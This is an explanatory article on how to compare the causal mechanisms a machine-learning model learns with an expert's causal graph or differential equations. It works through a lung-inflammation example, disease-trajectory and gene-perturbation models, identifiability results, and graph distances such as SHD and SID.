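# Comparing the Mechanisms a Model Learns with an Expert's Causal or Dynamical Model

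## Variables, mechanisms and expert models

A machine-learning model trained on data from a hospital, a factory or the atmosphere learns how the quantities in those data are associated. Specialists usually have their own account of which quantities cause others, and many have written it down as a diagram or a set of equations. Checking the model's forecasts isn't enough to show that the two accounts agree, because a model can forecast well for reasons a specialist would reject. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with the Oracle of Delphi, whose predictions were accurate but often ended in disaster for lack of understanding.

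Suppose a physician treats severe lung infections with an anti-inflammatory drug. She believes that the drug lowers inflammation and that inflammation damages the lung. Her hospital trains a neural network on past records to forecast lung damage, and engineers find three numbers inside it that track treatment, inflammation and damage. She can read all three accurately for any patient. But the network might still compute damage directly from treatment, without using inflammation. It might also forecast more damage when the dose goes up, where she would expect less. What else must match before she can say the network works the way she thinks the disease does?

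The gap also appears in real medical models. In *Semi-Supervised Generative Models for Disease Trajectories*, Trottet, Schürch and colleagues (2024) modelled 5,673 patients with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease that attacks the skin and internal organs. Their model has 21 internal quantities, and training ties seven each to medical labels for the lung, heart and joints, so a doctor can follow a patient organ by organ. But the model's prior, its distribution for these quantities before any measurements come in, depends only on visit times, medication and demographics. It treats each quantity at each visit as independent of all the rest, so it contains no rule by which lung disease in March affects the heart in June. If the model has learned such a link, it is in the separate network that infers the quantities from a patient's measurements, where it has no explicit form to compare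 with a cardiologist's view.

Inflammation in the lung example is a latent variable, a quantity the model computes internally but the data do not directly contain. Qian, Zame and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs*, point out that intensive-care staff also cannot observe a COVID-19 patient's immune response and rely on stand-ins such as C-reactive protein, a noisy blood marker. In this example, a variable alignment matches a number in the network to the physician's idea of inflammation.

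A conditional dependency is how the distribution of one variable changes with the observed values of others, such as how much damage patients have at each level of inflammation. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, argue that a model's variables and mechanisms must both match the expert's, since a model can have the right concepts but relate them in ways nobody can follow. They use "mechanism" for any conditional distribution between concepts, which is broader than the causal definition above. The same patient records yield a distribution of damage given inflammation and one of inflammation given damage, but if inflammation causes damage, as the physician believes, only the first describes a mechanism in the causal sense.

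### Seeing a value and setting it

A structural causal model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the standard form, which for the physician's account comes to

treatment := N1

inflammation := f(treatment, N2)

damage := g(inflammation, N3)

The noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent of one another and stand for whatever else varies between patients. In the causal graph, treatment → inflammation → damage, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

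This graph has too few variables for a real ward, where doctors give the drug to the patients who look worst. Suppose half the patients arrive with a mild infection and half with a severe one. Without the drug, inflammation averages 4 in mild cases and 10 in severe ones, and the drug lowers it by 3. The doctors treat all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, so the records show an average of 7 for treated patients and 4 for untreated patients. The average across all patients would have been 4 if the hospital had treated everyone (mild cases at 1, severe at 7) and 7 if it had treated no one. Knowing that a patient got the drug is therefore a reason to expect more inflammation, even though the drug lowers it. A network trained on these records to predict inflammation from treatment will predict 7 for treated patients, which is a correct forecast for this ward.

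Setting a variable's value is an intervention. The simplest kind, as Marconato and colleagues define it, replaces the variable's own assignment with a constant. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (Peters, Bauer and Pfister, 2020) allows any replacement rule, so treating half the patients at random is also an intervention. In both cases the other assignments stay the same, so setting treatment removes its link to severity but keeps the drug's effect on inflammation. The direction of the links also matters. On the physician's graph, a ventilator that injures the lung raises damage but doesn't change inflammation, even though high damage in a chart is good evidence of high inflammation.

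An arrow in a causal graph is thus a statement about interventions. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, take it to mean that changing the cause changes the distribution of the effect while all the effect's other direct causes stay fixed. This reading assumes that the graph contains every common cause of any two of its variables, so the physician has to add severity, with arrows to treatment and to inflammation.

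Even with the corrected graph, the data may not determine the model's numerical values. Doctors on this ward treat every severe case, so the records would be the same whether the drug lowered the average for severe cases from 10 to 7 or did nothing and the average was 7 anyway. Peters and colleagues call such models observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data but different results from an intervention. Identifiability is the question of whether the data and assumptions leave only one answer.

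### The same example in time

Inflammation and damage develop over days, and many experts would rather describe how fast they change than what values they take. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for its change. With I for inflammation, D for damage and T for the drug's concentration in the lung, the physician might write

dI/dt = p − cI − kTI

dD/dt = aI − rD

The infection produces inflammation at rate p, and inflammation subsides by itself at rate c and faster with the drug. Inflammation causes damage at rate a, and the lung repairs itself at rate r. Published models are similar. *Mathematical framework for human SLE Nephritis* models kidney inflammation in lupus, where inflammatory mediators damage tissue and repair reduces the damage. In that model, damaged tissue also releases signals that cause more inflammation, which adds an arrow from damage back to inflammation.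 A physician who believes in that loop can add a term in D to the first equation.

Peters and colleagues extend the idea of intervention to such systems. An intervention replaces a variable's starting value, its equation, or both. For example, holding inflammation at 2 means setting its starting value to 2 and its rate of change to zero, while leaving the damage equation unchanged.

If inflammation is held constant, damage settles at aI/r. Doubling both a and r doesn't change that level, but the lung approaches it in half the time. Two models can therefore predict the same final damage for every patient but different damage on every earlier day.

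### Forms of expert model

An expert model is a specialist's account of the mechanisms, but few specialists can supply a full set of equations. The forms an expert model can take appear below, roughly from weak to strong.

| Form | In the lung example | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden links | Damage on day five cannot affect treatment on day one | A rule that computes earlier treatment from later damage |
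| Causal graph | Treatment affects damage only through inflammation | Damage that changes with treatment while inflammation stays fixed |
| Signs and monotone relations | More drug, less inflammation; more inflammation, more damage | A range in which more inflammation means less damage |
| Equations with unknown coefficients | The two equations above, with every coefficient positive | A drug effect that is the same at all levels of inflammation |
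| Equations with known coefficients | The same equations with k = 0.5 and the rest also fixed | A drug that works at half that rate |

De Felice and colleagues offer a definition that covers the whole range of expert models. The expert specifies a set of admissible conditional distributions, and a learned mechanism is aligned if it belongs to that set. A stronger expert model corresponds to a smaller set, so alignment with a weak one is easier to achieve. For example, a network that does not use treatment can still satisfy an expert model that only forbids certain links.

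Bang and colleagues write background knowledge as two lists, one of required links and one of forbidden links. Time order makes the second list easy to fill, since nothing measured later can cause something measured earlier. For example, if treatment and damage are independent given inflammation, the data fit a chain from treatment through inflammation to damage, the reversed chain, and a graph in which inflammation causes both of the others. Measuring treatment, inflammation and damage in that order, on separate days, rules out the last two graphs.

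A full causal graph requires more from the expert, because each missing arrow is also a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Experts do not always agree on the graph. Bang and colleagues cite work on depression in early old age in which experts' graphs differed considerably from each other and from the graph an algorithm inferred from data. The experts later found several of the algorithm's links plausible.

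A sign on each arrow shows whether the cause raises or lowers its effect. A physician may be sure of a sign but unable to draw the rest of the graph, which is why the order is only rough. *Outcome Prediction in Mathematical Models of Immune Response to Infection* describes a model that can mostly be read as signed arrows. Bacteria or other pathogens activate neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Neutrophils kill the pathogen and cause damage, and a high neutrophil level raises cortisol, which brings the neutrophils down again. Signs alone don't give the net result of opposing effects. Qian and colleagues warn that a suppressed immune response is dangerous in a patient with a second infection. Once the physician adds that route to her graph, the drug lowers damage along one path and raises it along another, and she needs magnitudes to work out whether damage rises or falls overall.

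Equations give the size of each effect, or at least include a coefficient for it. Qian and colleagues model dexamethasone, a steroid given for COVID-19, with five variables: the innate immune response, the drug's concentration in lung tissue and in blood plasma, the viral load, and the slower adaptive immune response. The drug enters the equation for the innate response as a loss term, a coefficient times the immune response times the concentration in the lung. This form assumes that the same dose reduces the response more when the response is stronger. The pharmacologists specify the form of the equations and know that the coefficients are positive, but the values have to be estimated from data. The coefficients are known only for the simulated patients, for whom Qian and colleagues set two exponents to 2 and all other parameters to 1.

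*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) similarly ranks models by the questions each kind can answer. A purely statistical model predicts only while conditions stay the same. A causal graph with its probabilities also covers interventions. A structural causal model adds counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened to one particular patient. Differential equations rank highest because they add physical insight. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes how to answer a counterfactual question by working out the noise values from what did happen and then applying the intervention with those values unchanged. If the drug really lowers inflammation by 3 points, a treated severe case with inflammation of 8 is one point above the average for treated severe cases, and would have been at 11 without the drug.

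A strong expert model can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues assume that theirs is correct but name two ways it might fail. An equation could have the wrong form, or the variables could depend on something outside the model. *Counterfactual Probabilistic Diffusion with Expert Models* (2025) illustrates the second problem. It uses a version of the same dexamethasone equations that omits the adaptive immune response, which helps to clear the virus in the fuller version. Both versions are expert models of the same drug in the same disease, but a network that matched either exactly would contradict the other.

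### What to compare with the expert model

The physician can compare her account with the dependencies among the model's own variables, with the model's input-output behaviour, or with the computation inside the network. These comparisons can give different results for the same network.

If a model has named variables and rules connecting them, the dependencies among those variables can be compared with the ones in an expert's model. Often a model has the named variables but not the rules. De Felice and colleagues describe an engineer whose model accurately represents temperature, thermal stress and wear but connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can inspect each value but cannot see how one influenced another.

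A researcher can observe any model's input-output behaviour, even when its internals are hidden. The physician can change the treatment input and see how the forecast changes, but this is an intervention on the network rather than on a patient. In the ward example above, the network's forecast rises from 4 to 7 when she switches treatment on. That is an accurate finding about the network, but it would be a bad reason to withhold the drug.

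A network's correct behaviour also doesn't determine how it computes its answers. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes "A and B" correctly for all four input pairs. An interchange intervention, which overwrites part of a network's activation with the value it has on another input, can test whether the first hidden unit carries A and the second carries B. The test runs the network with A false and B true, but gives the first unit the value it has when both are true. If the units carried A and B in this way, the output should switch to true. Instead, the output is −0.26, and anything at or below zero counts as false. The same test succeeds after the two hidden values are rotated by 20 degrees, so the failure rules out only this assignment of variables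 to units. A verdict about internal computation therefore always depends on an alignment map, the function that translates activations into the expert's variables.

Whichever of these the physician examines, "agreement" can mean several things.

- Two models have the same graph if the same variables directly influence the same others.
- They have the same functional form if each influence follows the same kind of rule, with the same sign and shape and, in the strictest version, the same coefficients.
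- They respond alike to intervention if setting matched variables to matched values has matching effects; when one of the models is a network and the settings are to its activations, this is the idea behind causal abstraction.
- They have the same dynamics if matched starting states lead to matching paths over time, perhaps after an invertible change of coordinates, which mathematicians call a conjugacy.

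## Why matching the variables does not settle the mechanisms

All of these comparisons depend on a variable alignment. Marconato and colleagues define alignment by imagining that the expert has a knob for each of her concepts and watches the model's variables as she turns them. The variables align with her concepts under two conditions:

- Each variable follows one concept. While that concept stays fixed, the variable stays the same even if she changes all the others. Every concept has at least one variable that follows it.
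- The variable moves in a consistent direction. Raising the concept always raises the variable on average, or always lowers it.

Each model variable M is a function of the concept G it corresponds to and independent noise N, written M = μ(G, N). Averaged over the noise, μ either only rises or only falls as G increases.

The second condition matters because a variable could contain everything about inflammation but in a scrambled order. If inflammation levels of 1, 2 and 3 gave values of 7, 2 and 9, a physician could not tell from a falling value whether the patient was getting better. The definition allows harmless differences, such as a model storing a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A looser version matches groups of variables instead of single ones, so a model may store an object's position as an angle and a distance where the expert uses x and y coordinates, provided she can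 follow the conversion.

The definition becomes harder to interpret when one concept influences another. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. Suppose a model reads both from a photograph. When someone heats the metal, its colour changes, which changes the photograph, and both of the model's variables change as they should. But temperature affects colour in the metal, and the model's own causal graph may have no arrow from temperature to colour. In that case, overwriting the model's temperature variable leaves its colour variable unchanged, so the model lacks the mechanism even though its variables align perfectly with the metal's temperature and colour.

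Alignment scores do not detect this problem. One common score comes from fitting a linear regression that predicts the expert's concepts from the model's variables, then checking whether each variable helps predict only one concept. Marconato and colleagues found no existing score suitable for concepts that influence one another, as the concepts in an expert's causal graph usually do.

### What the labels constrain in a disease model

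Engineers often align a model's variables with an expert's by training on labels. The systemic sclerosis model of Trottet and colleagues has two labels for each organ: whether the disease involves it, and a stage from 1 to 4. For each label, a small "guidance" network predicts the label from the seven latent variables reserved for that organ. Training rewards accurate labels, accurate reconstruction of the clinical measurements, and latent values that stay close to the prior.

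The labels do organise the latent variables. *Modeling Complex Disease Trajectories using Deep Generative Models with Semi-Supervised Latent Processes* (Trottet, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the model with the same 21 variables. It compares plots of that model's latent space and the latent space of a model trained without guidance networks. The stages of heart disease separate much more clearly in the guided model. But the labels do not determine most of the model's structure.

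| Part of the model | What the labels constrain |
|---|---|
| Seven lung variables | Together they must predict lung involvement and stage |
| Seven heart variables | Together they must predict heart involvement and stage |
| Seven joint variables | Together they must predict arthritis and its stage |
| A single variable within a group | Nothing; the seven can divide the information in any way |
| Information about other organs | Nothing; lung variables may also carry information about the heart |
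| Links between organs | Nothing |
| Change from visit to visit | Forecasts of later labels, but not the rule that produces them |

The last row needs some explanation. During training, the network receives a patient's first few visits and predicts the labels for all of the patient's visits, so the loss penalizes bad forecasts. However, the network computes the latent variables for every visit directly from the past measurements, not from the latent variables of the previous visit.

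The researchers suggest a continuous-time prior with a separate random curve for each latent variable, which would connect each variable to its own past but still not to another organ. The model also has no drug effect that a doctor could compare with her own view. The general design accepts medication as an input, but the version fitted to these patients uses only visit times and demographics.

Even an association between two labels may come from their definitions. In this model, the heart stage is the patient's grade of breathlessness. The same grade is one of several criteria for the lung stage, and the most severe criterion the patient meets determines that stage. A patient whose breathlessness worsens from grade 2 to grade 3 therefore moves to heart stage 3 and to lung stage 2 or higher, whichever organ caused the change. Trottet and colleagues call these definitions preliminary.

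They also sorted the patients' trajectories into three clusters. In the most severe, the predicted probabilities of lung and heart involvement rise together. This could happen because lung disease strains the heart, as a cardiologist might infer, but also because heart disease harms the lung or the autoimmune disease attacks both organs independently. The labels could also contribute, since a recent worsening of "cardiopulmonary manifestations" counts towards heart involvement even if it began in the lung.

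### The argument and its premises

The general argument behind these examples is short:

1. Labels constrain the values of a model's variables.
2. Many different mechanisms produce the same joint distribution of values.
3. Labels therefore leave the mechanism open.

Labels sometimes constrain the variables less than premise 1 suggests. Marconato and colleagues discuss concept leakage, in which a variable carries information about a concept it isn't supposed to represent. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to read the shape and size of a white figure at the centre of an image, with complete labels for both. They then moved the figures towards the corners and used a classifier to predict, from only the model's shape and size variables, whether each figure was closer to the top right or the bottom left. The classifier beat chance, even though a figure's actual shape and size are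 useless for predicting its position.

Leakage can also hide a difference in mechanism. Suppose the physician's network computes damage only from its inflammation variable, as her graph requires. If that variable also carries information about treatment, the network can still use treatment directly to compute damage, which her graph forbids, even though its diagram matches hers.

In other cases, labels constrain the mechanisms more than premise 1 suggests. If a hospital assigns treatment at random and doctors then label inflammation, the labels show the effect of an intervention. The premise therefore applies only to labels from ordinary records, where nobody intervened on the variables.

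Two variables are enough to show that premise 2 is true. Let X and Y be perfectly labelled, for example as the severity of lung and heart disease, with an average of 0. In model 1, X causes Y:

X := N1

Y := 0.8X + N2

In Model 1, X := N1 and Y := 0.8X + N2, where the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0, and have variance 1 for N1 and 0.36 for N2. Y then has variance 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. Model 2 swaps the variables, so that Y := N1 and X := 0.8Y + N2. Both variables still have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. For normal variables, the means, variances and covariance determine the whole joint distribution, so the two models predict the same data.

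Among patients with X = 2, the average of Y is 1.6 in both models. If an intervention sets X to 2, the equation for Y in model 1 still applies and gives an expected value of 1.6. In model 2, the intervention replaces the equation for X, but X has no influence on Y, so the expected value of Y stays at 0.

A third model fits the same data. A hidden variable C with variance 1 causes both X and Y, each with a coefficient of √0.8 and its own noise of variance 0.2. The covariance is still 0.8, but setting either variable does not change the other.

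| Model | Average Y among cases with X = 2 | Expected Y after setting X to 2 | Expected X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| C causes both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The three models are observationally equivalent, so more patients or more accurate labels would not help to choose between them.

The first two are an example of Markov equivalence. Two causal graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent if knowing one does not help predict the other once certain other variables are known. The graphs X → Y and Y → X imply no independences, so any joint distribution of X and Y fits both. It can be written as either p(x)p(y | x) or p(y)p(x | y).

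Some graphs leave a distinctive pattern in the data. Suppose that infection and smoking each raise inflammation and are unrelated in the population. Among patients with high inflammation they become related, because a non-smoker with high inflammation probably has a serious infection. Reversing either arrow would destroy this pattern, so data can reveal both directions. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same cases of two unlinked causes with a common effect. Researchers often draw all the equivalent graphs as one graph and leave off the arrowheads that the data cannot determine. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, describe this as an early form of abstraction, in which a coarser graph replaces a detailed one.

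An assumption about the form of the mechanism can also let a researcher tell which variable is the cause. Suppose X takes only the values −1 and 1, and Y is 0.8X plus normal noise. Nobody can write X as a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y, because X has only two possible values and their odds change with Y. A researcher who is sure that the noise is additive and independent can therefore conclude that X causes Y. Without that assumption, suitable equations exist in both directions.

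The conclusion thus holds for labels from ordinary records, unless someone adds assumptions about form, knowledge of time order, or data from interventions.

### What causal representation learning proves

Causal representation learning studies what such additions can achieve when the variables are unknown. It aims to recover both the latent variables and the causal graph that connects them from data such as images or gene measurements. These two problems depend on each other, because the choice of variables can change the graph. In the example above, (X + Y)/√2 and (X − Y)/√2 are independent, so the same data also fit a model with these as its variables and no link between them.

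Results in this field concern identifiability. Li and colleagues call a model identifiable up to some equivalence if every candidate model that predicts the same data is equivalent to it. For example, two models might count as equivalent if they differ only in the order and scale of their variables.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) consider independent, normally distributed latent variables that drift over time, and a network that learns by predicting its own representation of the next observation. Without further assumptions, the network recovers the latent variables only up to a rotation, so each of its variables may mix several true ones. No test of the variables' distribution can detect this mixing, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged.

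Zheng and colleagues separate latent variables by how they affect observations. Suppose one variable moves a cup and changes some pixels, while another moves a knife and changes others. After a rotation, each mixed variable changes both sets of pixels. They therefore search for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latent variables and observations. They prove that this recovers every variable up to sign and order, as long as no two affect exactly the same observations and no effects cancel out. But the theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent of each other, so there are no links between them to find.

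Theorems that allow links between the latent variables usually need data from interventions. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) summarises two, by Ahuja and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2024). Both use separate groups of observations, some made under normal conditions and some after an intervention. Li and colleagues discuss a theorem by Brehmer and colleagues (2022) that uses pairs of observations, each showing the same case before and after an unknown intervention.

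| Result | Data | Main conditions | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Successive observations | Independent normal variables that affect different sets of observations | Each variable, up to sign and order |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Separate groups | Each intervention changes one latent variable; a polynomial turns latent variables into observations | The variables up to a linear mixture and a shift |
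| Zhang and colleagues | Separate groups | As above, with further conditions on the causal graph | Each variable, up to order, scale and shift |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Before-and-after pairs | Known number of variables; interventions sometimes change each one alone | Each variable up to a smooth, reversible rescaling, and the full graph up to relabelling |
| Li and colleagues | Before-and-after pairs | Interventions may change several variables at once | A coarser version of the variables and graph |

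Few experts can change every variable in a system separately. Li and colleagues therefore ask what remains identifiable when interventions affect arbitrary groups of variables, and find that this depends on the groups. For example, if every available drug changes inflammation and blood clotting together, a model may learn from the data how the pair affects lung damage but not how the two affect each other. A physician whose graph has an arrow from inflammation to clotting could not check that arrow against the model.

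Pairs and separate groups suit different fields. Pairs contain more information about each case, since everything the intervention did not affect stays the same. Li and colleagues consider pairs realistic for systems observed over time, where a random intervention may occur at any step. Separate groups are more practical in biology, where researchers know which experiment produced which data.

### Tests on real systems

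These theorems describe what unlimited data would determine if their assumptions were true. They do not guarantee that a network trained on a finite dataset will find the answer. Researchers usually check their methods on synthetic data generated to fit the assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) points out that such checks reveal little about how methods perform on real problems, and offers a physical test instead, an optical experiment on the polarization of light, which physicists understand well. The experiment is designed to match the core assumptions of causal representation learning, so a method meant for general use should work on it. Because the true causes are known, researchers can compare a method's answer with them directly.

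Cell biology has no such answer key for most of its mechanisms, but it has data from many interventions. De la Fuente and colleagues used data from Perturb-seq, which disrupts one or more genes and then measures gene activity in individual cells. Their model, SENA-discrepancy-VAE, builds on a method by Zhang and colleagues. Its first layer has one unit for each of several hundred known biological processes. Genes that belong to a process feed into its unit at full strength. A setting called λ determines how much other genes can contribute, and when λ = 0 they contribute nothing.

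The next layer combines the processes into latent variables. Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise term, and training sets the weights. Biologists supplied the gene lists that define the processes, but the model learned from data how the latent variables influence each other.

The researchers tested whether disrupting a gene changes the named processes that contain it more than the others, as it should if the first layer works. It did for almost all of the 37 genes they examined, at every number of latent variables they tried.

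They have less evidence for the links. They drew the ten strongest links in a version with 105 latent variables and discussed three of them. One runs from a variable associated with hydrogen peroxide production to one associated with the shaping of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Earlier studies had found that hydrogen peroxide makes these cells multiply. Another runs from a variable associated with several processes, including the production of catechol compounds, to the hydrogen peroxide variable. Catecholamines, which are catechol compounds, can produce hydrogen peroxide when the body breaks them down.

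These matches are encouraging but easy to find. A latent variable with several processes offers several chances to match something in the literature, and the researchers do not report how many links the literature contradicts. The cells also came from a leukaemia line, not from blood vessels, so a known effect in endothelial cells is only indirect evidence about the leukaemia cells.

De la Fuente and colleagues also checked whether the links were stable by training the model with four values of λ and comparing the signs of the links. With five latent variables, most links had the same sign in at least three of the four versions. This is weak evidence of stability, because a link with random signs would meet that criterion 62.5% of the time. For most links, the average weight was also at least twice as large as its standard deviation across versions, which is stronger evidence. But stability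 is not evidence that the links point in the right direction, because a method that always chose model 2 in the example above would be perfectly stable even though it would be wrong whenever X causes Y.

Good predictions don't show that the mechanisms are right either. The researchers tested the model on 131 pairs of genes that were disrupted only one at a time in its training data. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual cells, so lower scores are better. With 105 latent variables, the original method scored 1.60. The new model scored 1.58 with λ = 0.1 and 1.75 with λ = 0, the version whose links they drew. Each score measures the predictions of the whole model, so an incorrect link could go undetected if other parts compensated for it.

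The interventions also covered few of the latent variables. In the original method, 105 single-gene disruptions acted on only eight or nine variables, even when many more were available, and more than half of them acted on just one or two. The new model showed a similar pattern. Most variables therefore had no intervention of their own that could confirm their effects on others. In a second dataset, from another leukaemia line, both models assigned all 28 single-gene conditions to the same latent variable, possibly because those disruptions had similar effects on the cells.

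De la Fuente and colleagues trace part of the problem to the assumption that each intervention changes only one latent variable. Most genes take part in several processes, so a single variable has to represent all the processes that a disruption affects. If two disruptions affect overlapping sets of processes, the model has to merge them as well. They recommend that future methods drop the assumption. The theorem by Li and colleagues doesn't need it, but it requires before-and-after pairs, whereas these experiments compare separate groups of cells.

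## Agreement about which variables influence which

The most basic way to compare a model with an expert's diagram is to check whether their causal graphs have the same arrows. A researcher first has to obtain a graph from the model, then measure how far it is from the expert's. Both steps involve choices that can change the result.

### Obtaining a graph from a model

Some models contain their graph explicitly. The gene model of De la Fuente and colleagues computes each latent variable as a weighted sum of its causes, so each nonzero weight is an arrow in the graph. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose how close to zero a weight must be to count as no arrow.

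If a neural network connects the variables, no single weight represents the influence of one variable on another. A researcher can instead use the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. An arrow from A to C then means that the model's value for C changes when A changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Checking the derivative at one point isn't enough, because it can be zero there even if C depends on A. For example, if C = A², the derivative is zero at A = 0.

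Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis*, obtain graphs in this way. Their model, CaDRe, learns how noise terms produce the observed variables. The difficulty is that noise in one variable also reaches that variable's indirect effects. Take a simple chain:

A := N1

B := 2A + N2

C := 3B + N3

Substitution gives C = 6N1 + 3N2 + N3, so the noise in A changes C even though there is no arrow from A to C. Solving for the noise terms gives N3 = C − 3B, which removes the indirect route because it does not contain A. CaDRe does the equivalent calculation by inverting the Jacobian of a neural network, and its training penalises extra arrows and cycles. Fu and colleagues have to assume "functional faithfulness" to read the result as a causal graph. This means that the nonzero derivatives correspond exactly to the causal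 links.

Conditional-independence tests need only the variables' values, not the function that produced them. The PC algorithm, a standard method that uses these tests, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some set of the others, then adds the arrowheads that the data can determine. A remaining link means that the two variables were dependent given every set the algorithm tested. That dependence may still come from a hidden common cause, and a link may be missing only because there were too few data to detect a weak effect.

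These tests can give misleading results on a model's latent variables. In the earlier example of the heated metal, a test would link the model's temperature and colour variables even if the model used neither to compute the other.

In time series, an arrow can run from one variable's past to another's present, so time order determines its direction. The usual method is Granger causality: X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves a forecast of Y that already uses the past of Y and of every other variable. In *Causal networks for climate model evaluation and constrained projections*, Nowack, Runge and colleagues (2020) explain that this method misses many real links when there are many variables. They use an algorithm called PCMCI, which first selects the few past values that matter for each variable and then tests every link given only those values. A lagged link therefore means that X's past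 contains information about Y that the selected values lack. It is evidence of an influence only if nothing unmeasured drives both X and Y.

### Two graphs with one mistake each

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables that two graphs connect differently, whether an arrow is missing, extra or reversed. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) counts a reversed arrow as one difference. Other papers count it as two, one arrow to remove and one to add, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

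Let the expert's graph be A → B → C, where A is treatment, B is inflammation and C is damage. Suppose one learned graph adds an arrow A → C, and another reverses A → B. Both are at Hamming distance 1 from the expert's graph. But a physician who trusted the reversed graph would conclude that inflammation determines who gets treated and that treatment affects neither inflammation nor damage.

Peters and Bühlmann proposed the structural intervention distance (SID) to measure this difference. If the expert's graph is true, SID is the number of ordered pairs (X, Y) for which someone using the learned graph could wrongly infer how setting X by intervention affects Y, even with unlimited observational data.

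The calculation depends on the parents of X, which are its direct causes in the learned graph. If Y is a parent of X, setting X leaves Y's distribution unchanged. Otherwise, the person adjusts for the parents:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

Here do(x) means that an intervention sets X to x, and the sum runs over all values z of the parents. In the hospital ward, we would compare treated and untreated patients separately among mild and severe cases, then average the results. If X has no parents, the formula reduces to p(y | x), the distribution of Y among cases observed with X = x.

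The table applies this rule to all six pairs. "B given A" stands for p(b | a), and "B unchanged" means the intervention has no effect on B.

| Intervention and outcome | Expert's graph | With A → C added | With A → B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, observe B | B given A | B given A | B unchanged (wrong) |
| Set A, observe C | C given A | C given A | C unchanged (wrong) |
| Set B, observe A | A unchanged | A unchanged | A given B (wrong) |
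| Set B, observe C | C given B | C given B | C given B |
| Set C, observe A | A unchanged | A unchanged | A unchanged |
| Set C, observe B | B unchanged | B unchanged | B unchanged |

Most entries follow directly from the rule, but the effect of A on C in the reversed graph takes an extra step. B is now a parent of A, so the formula is Σ p(c | a, b) p(b). In the expert's chain, A adds no information about C once B is known, so p(c | a, b) equals p(c | b) and the sum is p(c). The person therefore wrongly concludes that A has no effect on C. By the same reasoning, the reversed graph gives the right answer for the effect of C on A.

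SID is therefore 0 for the graph with the added arrow and 3 for the reversed graph. Comparing the independences that the graphs imply would instead favour the reversed graph. It is Markov equivalent to the expert's graph, since both imply that A and C are independent given B, while the graph with the added arrow implies no independences.

A graph can have an SID of 0 and still disagree with the expert's. Peters and Bühlmann prove that any acyclic graph that contains all the expert's arrows scores 0, however many others it has. The extra arrows lead only to unnecessary adjustments, which are harmless with unlimited data. But if the physician's main claim is that the drug affects damage only through inflammation, an extra arrow directly from the drug to damage contradicts that claim, and only the Hamming distance counts that arrow as an error.

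SID also depends on which graph is the reference. If the graph with A → C were true and the chain were the learned graph, SID would be 1 rather than 0. Someone using the chain to find the effect of C on A would adjust only for B, and would mistake the remaining association between A and C for an effect of C.

SID also does not measure the size of an error. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues, 2023) considers a variable with two causes, one ten times as influential as the other. Leaving out either arrow gives a Hamming distance of 1 and a SID of 1. The paper's continuous version of SID, which uses data to compare the predicted distributions, gives 0.23 for leaving out the weak arrow and 0.39 for leaving out the strong one.

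### Choosing a distance for a purpose

SID assumes one particular way of using a graph. Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024) generalise SID in *Adjustment Identification Distance*. They take a rule for deriving a formula for each causal effect from a graph, apply it to the learned graph, and count the formulas that would be wrong if the reference graph were true. The rule can be changed to match how different users would derive these formulas.

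| Distance | What the user does with the graph |
|---|---|
| Structural Hamming distance | Looks up which direct links exist |
| Parent adjustment distance (the same as SID for acyclic graphs) | Calculates effects by adjusting for the direct causes of the treatment |
| Ancestor adjustment distance | Trusts the causal order and adjusts for everything upstream of the treatment |
| Optimal adjustment distance | Adjusts for the set of variables that gives the most precise estimate |

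All three adjustment distances give 0 and 3 in the A, B, C example, but they can differ widely on larger graphs. Suppose ten variables have a fixed causal order, and each one affects all the later ones. A learned graph that contains only the chain from each variable to the next has the right order but lacks most of the arrows. By Henckel and colleagues' formula, its parent adjustment distance is 64 out of a possible 90. Its ancestor adjustment distance is 0, because adjusting for all of a variable's ancestors still gives the correct effects.

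Many algorithms return a Markov equivalence class instead of one graph. Henckel and colleagues handle this by counting "the graph does not determine this effect" as an answer that can be right or wrong. The expert's chain and the reversed graph belong to the same class, so replacing each with its class reduces the distance between them from 3 to 0. The class determines none of the six effects, so a careful user would not try to calculate them.

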